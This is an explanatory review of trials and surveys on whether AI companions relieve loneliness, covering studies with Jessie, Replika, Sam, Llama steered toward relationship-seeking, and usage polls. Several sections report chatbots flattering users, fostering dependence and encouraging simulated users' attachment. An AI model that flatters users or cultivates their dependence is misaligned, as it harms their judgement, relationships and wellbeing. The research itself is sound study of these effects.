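A friendly chatbot seems to relieve loneliness better than an efficient one. In May 2024, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,381 people to spend 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One was a caring version of Jessie, one was a capable but unemotional assistant, and one could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points (0.30 SD) with Jessie and by 2.1 points (0.07 SD) with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the limited bot.

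The participants also rated how well the chatbot had understood them, with statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". Jessie averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12. In a statistical model, these ratings explained at least twice as much of Jessie's advantage as ratings of competence did. Because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, the trial is good evidence that Jessie's manner matters. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason, because researchers can't randomly assign people to feel heard. Someone whose mood happened to improve during the chat might have rated Jessie as more understanding as a result.

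Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, especially after answering the same loneliness questions twice. In another experiment, 713 people answered them only at the end, and people who used Jessie were still less lonely than those who used the limited bot (25.6 against 36.9, or 0.40 SD). An earlier questionnaire can't explain that difference, but participants could still have guessed the aim in other ways.

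Writing about oneself may account for most of the relief, as Sotala suggested when he compared chatbots to journals. The version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), includes a new test of this and concludes that self-disclosure and distraction alone can't explain the relief. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), an account of a seminar De Freitas gave at a Thai business school, reports that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling or YouTube did, and that the loneliest people benefited most. Some of their improvement would probably have happened without a chatbot, because people with extreme scores on a questionnaire tend to score closer to the average the next time.

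### Does the relief add up?

Talking to a chatbot seems to relieve loneliness for a while each day without making people less lonely the next day. In April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues had one group talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while another group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. This version of Jessie ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. Of the people who finished the week, 314 had used the chatbot and 362 hadn't.

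Jessie's users averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 SD. The fall was largest on the first day and then stayed about the same. This is evidence that the effect isn't only novelty, at least within a week. But in a study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, 118 people talked to Mitsuku, an older and less capable chatbot, seven times over three weeks and liked it less as time went on.

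But the relief seems to have worn off by the next day. On the second, third and fifth days, the people without a chatbot scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1, about what Jessie's users averaged before their chats. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and Jessie's users didn't improve more than the others. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily survey itself caring, though it took them less than a minute and a half.

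De Freitas himself now writes, in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions". The title *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* is therefore easy to misread. The experiments show that a chat makes people feel less lonely for a while, but they can't show that having a companion makes people less lonely in the long run.

### Texting a stranger

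A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested for lasting changes in loneliness. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. They randomly assigned each student to a daily task for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student. Some texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence about their lives. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* explains that the students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15, so the second score wasn't a reaction to a chat that had just ended.

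Only the students who texted each other became significantly less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for both Sam's users and the students who wrote a sentence a day. Sam did improve its users' moods. They also felt as close to Sam as the others felt to the students they texted, according to Barratt (2026), who summarised the trial for the British Psychological Society. It seems people can feel close to a chatbot after two weeks without becoming much less lonely.

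Jessie did better than journaling and Sam didn't, but these results are compatible. The experiments with Jessie measured loneliness minutes after a chat, and Sam's users also felt better that soon after chatting.

Li's explanation is that students could look after a human partner. Students who talked to Sam expressed much less empathy than students who talked to each other, although Sam expressed more than the human partners did. "You never have the chance to give something back," Li says of chatbots. This fits Lott and Hasselberger's point that people thrive by loving as well as by being loved. But the researchers used another language model to rate empathy, and Barratt doubts whether its ratings are reliable. The researchers also didn't vary how much the students could give back, so Li's explanation is still a guess.

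There are more ordinary explanations. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs first met briefly in the laboratory, and a fellow student can invite someone to a party. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. If it couldn't, the comparison may have been between a new acquaintance and a helpful stranger who forgot each day's conversation. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the trial is weak evidence about people who are. That can't explain Sam's poor result, though, because the students with human partners had no more room to improve.

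The trial may also understate the advantage of human company, because each successful pairing made two people less lonely. If one student in a pair had used Sam instead, the other would have needed a new partner.

### Replika against word games

The 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano compared using Replika with a solitary pastime, playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Princeton University funded the trial, with support from a National Science Foundation fellowship. All participants sent daily screenshots to prove they had done their task, and 155 of the 183 finished. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships.

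With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 SD. Its result makes a large benefit or harm from ten minutes a day unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one.

One difference was that, after one week and after two, Replika users agreed more than word-game players that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale). This difference had gone by the end of the third week. On this evidence, chatbots don't immediately weaken the urge to find company, which was Bloom's worry. But participants weren't asked whose company they wanted, so some may have wanted to see a friend and others to get back to Replika.

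People were less likely to keep using Replika after the trial than to keep playing Wordle and the other word games. Four weeks later, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had continued, compared with 22% of the Replika users. Barratt reports a similar pattern among the UBC students, 13% of whom chose to continue with Sam, compared with 33% who continued with their human partner.

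This is reassuring about the average person who tries a companion at a researcher's request. But six of the 65 Replika users in the follow-up were still chatting a month later, and the trial is too small to show whether people like them become dependent. Continuing to do something also isn't the same as depending on it, since hardly anyone regrets a habit of playing Wordle every morning.

### Seeing a person in Replika

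Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the Replika group. They argue that anthropomorphism mediates the chatbot's social impact, which means that it is a link in a chain of causes:

1. People who want company more at the start see more humanity in Replika.
2. People who see more humanity in Replika report that it has affected their social lives more.
3. So wanting company leads to a larger impact, partly by way of anthropomorphism.

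The researchers estimated how much of the effect passes through anthropomorphism by multiplying the strengths of the two links, 0.54 and 0.30. The result, 0.16, is a little over half of the total association of 0.29 between wanting company and reported impact.

The calculation depends on the assumption that each link is causal, but both are only correlations. Enjoying the conversations might have led some people to rate Replika as both more human and more helpful. Others may give high ratings to everything.

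Some word-game players attributed human qualities to the games, and those who did so more also reported a greater impact on their social lives (a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for Replika). This is probably because the same people tend to agree with both kinds of question, since attributing human qualities to a word game is unlikely to change someone's social life. The correlation was stronger for Replika, so this tendency may not fully explain the Replika result.

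The trial measured social impact with two questions about how harmful or helpful the task had been for participants' social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends. To answer, participants had to judge what had caused a change in their own lives, which is what a trial is meant to find out. People who saw Replika as more human tended to say that it had helped. But their scores on the separate social health questionnaire, which didn't refer to Replika, were unrelated to how human they thought it was. A better test would give people more or less human-like versions of the same chatbot and ask their friends whether anything had changed.

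### What the chatbot replaces

The trials described so far compared a chatbot with another small task, and neither took up much of anyone's day. A French trial came closer to testing what happens when people add a chatbot to their daily lives. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) randomly assigned some people to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

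The people who talked to AI ended up lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than those who carried on as usual. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. But a trial with over 12,000 people can detect effects too small for anyone to notice in themselves, so it is more certain that the AI group fared worse than that the difference matters.

It is also unclear whether the AI caused the harm. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes prolong rumination and leave someone less inclined to go out. But being told to discuss personal matters every day might make people brood whether or not a chatbot replies. A third group that wrote in a diary every day would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. In the UBC trial, Sam's users did no worse than the students who wrote a sentence a day, as one would expect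 if the AI itself did no harm, but that trial was much smaller.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 SD. They also saw more people in person, and they didn't spend significantly more or less time working. Two weeks after the break, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 SD, though nearly 30% of the participants didn't answer that survey.

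About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it for company. Some said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT. An assistant can apparently displace small contacts between people even if nobody treats it as a companion. But others said spending less time on their devices gave them more free time or fewer distractions, so giving up something else on a screen might have helped them just as much. Participants' mood didn't improve significantly.

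Displacement could explain how a chatbot relieves loneliness every night and still leaves someone lonelier. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chat lowers the widower's loneliness by 6 points for two hours. Seven chats a week give him 84 point-hours of relief. A visit from his brother also lowers it by 6 points, but for all 16 of his waking hours that day, which gives him 96. If the chats lead him to put off one visit a week, he ends up lonelier overall, and he may never notice because he feels better after every chat. If they replace only television, he benefits, but his average loneliness falls by less than a point, a change that only the largest trials could detect.

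Some longer studies have found that AI companions reduce loneliness. PsyPost describes one in which people who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than a comparison group with access to counselling and health events. De Freitas cites a six-week study of college students in which a wellness-oriented companion reduced loneliness and made the students feel more connected to their university. The comparison group in that study got no app or other help. Neither result fits the view that chatbots always make people lonelier, though an app that encourages people to join in with university life might well have a different effect from one that keeps them talking.

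A large trial by MIT and OpenAI can't show how chatbots compare with people or other pastimes, because everyone in it used a chatbot. Surveys that follow people for a year can cover AI companions that people chose for themselves, but without random assignment they provide weaker evidence of cause and effect.

### Older people living alone

The students at UBC had thousands of potential friends within walking distance. Dunn, the trial's senior author, thinks AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people such as the elderly, but there is much less evidence about such people.

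*The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study of 34 people over 50 who lived alone and used an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, for three months. They became slightly less lonely, and those whose Echo had a screen improved more. One participant, a man in his sixties, used his to video-call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. If calls like this explain the improvement, the Echo helped by putting people in touch with each other rather than by keeping them company itself.

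Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Some of that decline may have happened anyway, which is hard to rule out without a comparison group of similar people who didn't use the chatbot. People often sign up for help when they feel worst, and they may feel better just because someone from the programme asks how they are.

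A useful trial for people like the widower would give one group a chatbot, give a second group regular phone calls from a volunteer, and let a third carry on as before. De Freitas and colleagues cite a programme in which trained callers rang people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and the loneliness of the people they called fell over four weeks. A council deciding how to spend its money needs to know whether a chatbot works as well as those calls. At ten at night the widower's alternative is television, so he only needs to know whether a chatbot is better than that.

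## Trials that change how the chatbot behaves

Even if the widower will talk to a chatbot at night whatever anyone advises, it may matter whether the chatbot asks about his hip, says it missed him or agrees with everything he says. Several trials have tested such differences by giving everyone a chatbot and changing how it behaves. The results are especially useful to companies and regulators, because changing a chatbot's manner is much easier than finding the widower a friend. But these trials can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

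### Voice, topic and time spent

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran one of the largest of these trials, which lasted 28 days. The trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups. Some people typed to the chatbot, some talked to a version with a neutral voice, and some talked to a version with a more engaging voice. Within each of these three modes, one group talked about whatever they liked, one about personal matters and one about impersonal matters. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

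The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation made a significant difference to any of these, although the conversations themselves did differ. The March 2025 version of the paper reported some advantages for voice, which people may still quote, but the revised October version doesn't support them. With about 327 people in each mode, the trial would probably have detected a difference of 0.25 SD between two modes but could have missed a much smaller one.

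The trial found that an engaging voice was about as good or bad for people as plain text. Everyone in it used a chatbot, so this null result doesn't mean that chatbots have no effect.

The trial's most worrying finding is that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on the whole, including more loneliness and dependence, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were also more dependent. But the trial didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. If a participant's best friend moved away in the second week, for example, he might have become lonelier and also chatted more, and a loneliness score from before the trial couldn't correct for that. OpenAI has also analysed how people use ChatGPT in practice, but that analysis wasn't an experiment.

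To find out whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness, researchers have to randomly assign some people to use chatbots more than others. The French trial and the ChatGPT break came closer to this, and in both, the people who used AI more ended up lonelier. This makes it more plausible that the chatbot caused some of the harm in the MIT trial, but neither trial shows what happens when someone goes from one hour of use a day to four.

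### A dial for relationship-seeking

An engaging voice is a fairly superficial feature, and critics worry more about relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute found a way to turn this behaviour up and down in Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download and modify (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

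A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it picks the next word. Kirk and colleagues used language models to write about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They then trained a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that they could add to the activations at one of the model's layers. The training adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. The researchers could then set the strength with a multiplier, λ:

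new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = +1 the model is strongly relationship-seeking, at −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as Meta released it.

The researchers steered the model rather than use the simpler method of writing "be warm" or "be formal" in its instructions, because participants could have undone those instructions by asking it to talk like a close friend. When the researchers simulated such requests, chatbots with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people also found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and found that its replies still made sense.

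The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% as the researchers raised λ from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than they used in the trials. People who got the warmer chatbot therefore probably got a more flattering one, and the trials can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

Kirk and colleagues ran two trials in 2025 with 3,534 British adults in total. The main trial had 2,028 participants, who chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. In both trials, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), to discuss emotional matters or debate government policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Since everyone in the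 main trial had the same daily task, its main comparisons avoid the problem with heavy users in the MIT trial.

The table compares people in the main trial who had a relationship-seeking chatbot (+0.5 or +1) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (−0.5 or −1). All ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference with relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
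| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| The chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less every year and still crave them as much as ever. Kirk and colleagues suspected that something similar, though milder, might happen with relationship-seeking chatbots.

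Liking did change as expected. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points. This was partly because people tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding chatbots rose by 0.19 points per conversation, so slightly more than half of the change came from people warming to them.

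This is a problem for developers who train chatbots on raters' preferences, because raters usually judge a reply or a short conversation, when a friendly manner has its greatest advantage. Someone who had used both chatbots for a month might still prefer the friendly one, but by much less.

The main measure of wanting was how strongly people agreed, at the end of each week, with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 6 points higher on average. The chatbots were assigned at random, so their behaviour must have caused most or all of that difference. People with a relationship-seeking chatbot also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. People who had only one session showed no such effect a month later.

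Kirk and colleagues also report that this sadness grew over the month, by about 2 points a week overall and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. But most of the growth came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good. The statement was about a break until Monday in the first week but about losing the chatbot in the fourth, so people might have agreed with it more even if they were no more attached. Meanwhile, their sense of being connected and understood fell by 1.7 points a week.

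The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't depend on what people said about their feelings. At the end of the main trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took longer but earned no extra pay. In this trial, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials. Relationship-seeking chatbots didn't get significantly more goodbyes overall than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

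### Why a moderate dose had the strongest pull

A more relationship-seeking chatbot wasn't always more appealing. Ratings of engagement, attachment, friendship and interest in future companionship were all highest at about +0.5 and lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the idea that a robot becomes disturbing when it looks almost human. Someone may enjoy a chatbot that jokes and asks about their day, but find it creepy when it says that it was lonely without them. This explanation is plausible, but the trial can't show what put people off because the vector changed jokes, claims of feelings and other behaviours at the same time. Incoherent replies are an unlikely cause, since people in the preliminary study found the model about equally coherent at every dose in this range.

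This result is only partly reassuring. It suggests that a company trying to please its users would tend to make a chatbot moderately clingy rather than as clingy as possible, because users would like an extremely clingy one less. But people also became most attached at that moderate level.

Chatbots on the market may already be becoming more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test messages to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another model score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The typical model from 2025 scored about the same as Llama with a dose of +0.28. They call this close to the dose with the greatest effect, which is a slight exaggeration, because +0.28 is about halfway between two of the doses they tested, 0 and +0.5. The evidence that scores are rising is stronger than the evidence that they are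 near the peak.

### One extra case for every 23 people

Averages can hide a minority who come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues fitted two trend lines to each participant's ratings over the month, one for liking (how engaging and likeable the chatbot was) and one for wanting (how sad the participant felt when a week's conversations ended). They assigned the 23% of participants whose liking fell and wanting rose to a "dependency" profile. Another 45% liked and wanted the chatbot more over time, 18% liked and wanted it less, and 14% liked it more but wanted it less.

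The dependency profile was more common with relationship-seeking chatbots. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more to be affected. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 250 of every 1,000 people with a relationship-seeking chatbot fitted the profile, compared with about 207 of every 1,000 with a relationship-avoiding one. The difference is about 43 per 1,000, or one extra case for every 23 people with a relationship-seeking chatbot.

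That figure is much less certain than it sounds. The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only whether relationship-seeking makes the profile more common, not rarer. The result was p = 0.025, so if relationship-seeking had no effect, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about one time in 40. A two-sided test would roughly double this to 0.05, right at the usual threshold for significance. About 800 people had each kind of chatbot, and a rough calculation gives a range from hardly any extra cases to one in every 12 people.

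Because the slopes could be of any size, the profile would also include people whom nobody would call dependent, such as a woman whose liking fell from 80 to 79 while her sadness rose from 10 to 12. Sadness rose for most people, perhaps because the trial was ending, so whether someone fitted the profile depended largely on whether their liking fell. Kirk and colleagues had already found that liking tended to fall with the relationship-seeking chatbots. Much of the extra risk may therefore be the same fading novelty, measured in a different way.

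The evidence is stronger for people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot, which is closer to how people use AI companions. Compared with people who debated policy with a cold chatbot, they had one extra case for every 11 people (p = 0.002), or roughly 27% against 18%. These cases were still counted using the same loose definition. The Replika trial is evidence on the other side, because more people kept playing word games than kept chatting. De Freitas thinks it complicates the idea that AI companions are inherently addictive. Whether any of these bonds is an addiction depends on what people give up for the chatbot, which trend lines can't show.

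### A month later, no healthier

People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100. This benefit shrank over the month and didn't lead to better emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires into a score for emotional health, mainly covering depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and a score for social health, mainly covering loneliness and contact with others. After four weeks, users of the two kinds of chatbot differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health and 0.04 SD in social health. These estimates are precise enough to make even a modest benefit of relationship-seeking unlikely. This fits the experiments with Jessie, in which people felt better after each chat but not from one day to the next.

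The topic made a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters finished the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people in a separate trial who had chatted only once. The people who talked about their feelings did about as well as the single-session group, while the people who debated policy did better. If that comparison is sound, the emotional conversations did no harm, and the difference arose because debating policy helped. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest.

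It also makes the paper's summary, that four weeks of AI use had "no discernible benefit", too broad. The policy group may have benefited a little. The trial's best evidence is about whether a warm manner adds anything to talking to a chatbot, and for health it seems to add very little. The widower might benefit as much from arguing about football with a rather dry chatbot as from talking about his feelings every night with a warm one, though nobody has tested this with lonely people of his age.

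People could easily tell whether their chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but memory made no difference to how much they liked it or to their health. Memory did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. Relationship-seeking chatbots gave people the impression of being remembered, even when the chatbots had no memory. New York's law uses memory as one sign that a chatbot is a companion, but this trial suggests that a chatbot's manner has more effect on how people see it. Memory might matter more over a year, when a chatbot would have much more to remember.

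### From tool to friend, and perhaps to someone

The largest effect in the table is on whether people saw the chatbot as more like a tool or a friend. Most still considered it a tool, but relationship-seeking moved ratings 14.5 points towards "friend". The change appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same.

At the end of the month, people who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot were also 11 points more inclined to say that AI assistants seem conscious, and about 5 points more inclined to say that AI really is conscious and can feel things such as pleasure and pain. Most participants still thought that it isn't conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on belief in AI consciousness a month later, so repeated conversations seem to matter.

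This is some of the best evidence for the first half of Suleyman's warning about AI that seems conscious, because the researchers changed the chatbot's behaviour and people's beliefs changed as a result. But an average shift of 5 points could mean that nearly everyone became slightly less sure that machines feel nothing, or that a few people became convinced they do, and the second possibility would worry Suleyman much more. The trial didn't test whether the new beliefs affected how anyone acted. It does show that people's opinions about machine consciousness can depend on a setting that a company chooses for other reasons, though not that the users were wrong.

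### Taking the user's side

The steering vector made the chatbot more sycophantic as well as warmer. Cheng and colleagues tested the two separately in one of their three experiments on sycophancy. They asked 804 people to imagine being in a quarrel adapted from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was at fault. Each participant took the role of the person the strangers had blamed, then read a chatbot's reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Half of the replies had a warm, human-like tone and half had a neutral, machine-like one.

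People who read an endorsement were 28% less willing to repair the quarrel, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour, than people who read disapproval. They also felt much more strongly that they were in the right. The tone made no significant difference to either result. In a similar experiment with 801 people, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Endorsement reduced willingness to repair the quarrel by 21%, whoever had supposedly written it. People trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

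This suggests that a chatbot can be warm without making its user more stubborn, as long as it will disagree, and that an "I am an AI" label won't protect anyone from flattery. But participants read only one reply, and a friendly tone might have more influence after a month, once the user trusts the chatbot. The best test would be to repeat the UK trial with four chatbots: one warm and flattering, one warm and frank, one cold and flattering, and one cold and frank.

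It is easy to give way in an imaginary quarrel, since nobody has to face the other person. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Those whose chatbot took their side were 10% less willing to make amends, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect was smaller than with imaginary quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault when the chatbot had disapproved of their behaviour, compared with 50% when it had endorsed it.

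The people who became less willing to apologise may not have been making a mistake. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, and some participants were surely in the right. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The researchers considered including one, but found that people often took a neutral reply as agreement. Designers face this problem too, because users may think a chatbot that only listens politely is taking their side.

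The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If the widower complains about his daughter, a chatbot could sympathise with him and still ask what her week has been like. But he may prefer a flattering reply. Participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted them more and were 13% more willing to use the same chatbot again. A company that measures success by ratings and return visits would probably keep the flattery.

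### Newer models

Companies have since replaced the models in these trials with newer ones. Llama-3.1-70B was far smaller than the leading models even when Kirk and colleagues used it, and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o, are several generations old. People probably still respond to flattery and warmth much as they did, but the newer chatbots may be more or less flattering or warm.

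In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that consumers could use for free in April 2026, two each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Another language model played the user. One of its four characters was Ray, a recently widowed 58-year-old retiree who starts with small talk. In some conversations, Ray stays on ordinary terms with the chatbot. In others, he grows fonder of it, treats it as a person, lets it make his decisions, or does all three, for up to 12 exchanges. Two models, including the one that had played the user, then scored each reply on whether it encouraged him or kept some distance.

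When the simulated users did all three, six of the eight chatbots encouraged them significantly more than they encouraged users on ordinary terms. Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that a company's training choices matter more than a model's size. If so, companies could reduce the behaviour.

The two scoring models' rankings of the eight chatbots agreed, but their estimates of how much each chatbot changed often differed, leading to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The study is therefore better evidence of which companies' chatbots encourage users most than of how strongly any of them does it. It also can't show what such encouragement does to people, because Ray isn't a real person whose relationships or mood could be affected. Only another trial with human users could show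 whether a month with one of these newer chatbots has the same effects as a month with Llama.

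## Surveys of users, once and a year later

Most people who talk to a chatbot every night chose to start, whereas people in the trials used one because researchers asked them to. Some nightly users have also continued for longer than any of the trials lasted. Researchers can survey these users, but it is hard to tell from a survey how the chatbot has affected them, or to establish how many of them there are.

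### How common it is

Before the month-long British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, participants answered questions about their own use of AI. In the past year, 33% had used it for emotional support or social contact, but only 4% did so every day. Estimates of how common this use is therefore depend on whether occasional use counts. Both figures may overstate use among the general public if people who volunteer to chat with an AI for a month are keener on it than most.

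Kirk and colleagues, who ran that trial, mention reports of companionship use as high as 70% among American teenagers. This figure comes from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology. It described AI companions to teenagers as digital friends or characters that they could text or talk to whenever they liked. Presenting the results, Robb counts as users the 758 of 1,060 teenagers (72%) who had ever tried one. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the teenagers used them at least a few times a month. Robb also found that teenagers overwhelmingly put human friends first.

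The China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% agreed that they would rather chat only with AI than talk to real people. It is unclear whether that means 20% of all the children or 20% of those who had used AI, which would be about 12% of all of them. A child might also agree because she felt that way one evening after a row with her parents, so the answer doesn't show that a fifth of Chinese children have stopped talking to people.

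The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have had a human friend too. The companion users were lonelier than the others, but Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell why.

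### One survey, several totals

The most detailed recent survey of American adults took place in May 2026. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) announced that 27% of adults who use the internet have "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. The full report, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), uses a much looser definition, counting anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One purpose was to amuse or entertain themselves, so someone who had asked ChatGPT for a limerick would count as an AI companion user.

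*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) gives results detailed enough to calculate figures for narrower definitions. People could choose several purposes, so the same person can be counted in more than one row.

| What counts | Share of the 27% | Share of all adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven purposes | 100% | 27% |
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
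| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

Without entertainment, the total could be between about 10% and 27%, depending on how many people chose only entertainment. About 8% of the "companion users" used chatbots only a few times a year. Of these, 76% had used AI for entertainment and 4% to discuss their feelings. These occasional users have little in common with the widower, who would count under most of the definitions in the table.

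The 27% also looks less striking given how many people use chatbots. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. The two surveys had different samples, but together they suggest that Elon's definition covers about half of chatbot users. Companionship in the ordinary sense is probably much rarer, at around one adult in twenty, which would still be over ten million Americans.

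Some questions also inflate the total by counting people who only know someone with an AI partner. The Harris Poll's *The latest trends in society and culture* repeats a finding that one in five high school students has had a romantic relationship with an AI "or knows someone who has". Suppose 10 students in a school of 1,000 have AI partners, and a different 20 classmates know about each of them. Then 210 students, or about one in five, could truthfully answer yes, although only 1% have an AI partner.

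The answers a survey offers also affect its results. The Independent's *‘I would rush home to speak to ChatGPT’* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people aged 18 to 29 in which one in four would rather talk to AI than to a real person. In Elon's survey only 11% preferred to talk to AI, even though all its respondents counted as companion users. Elon let people say that they valued both kinds of conversation similarly, and 27% did. Its respondents were also older on average, which may explain some of the gap.

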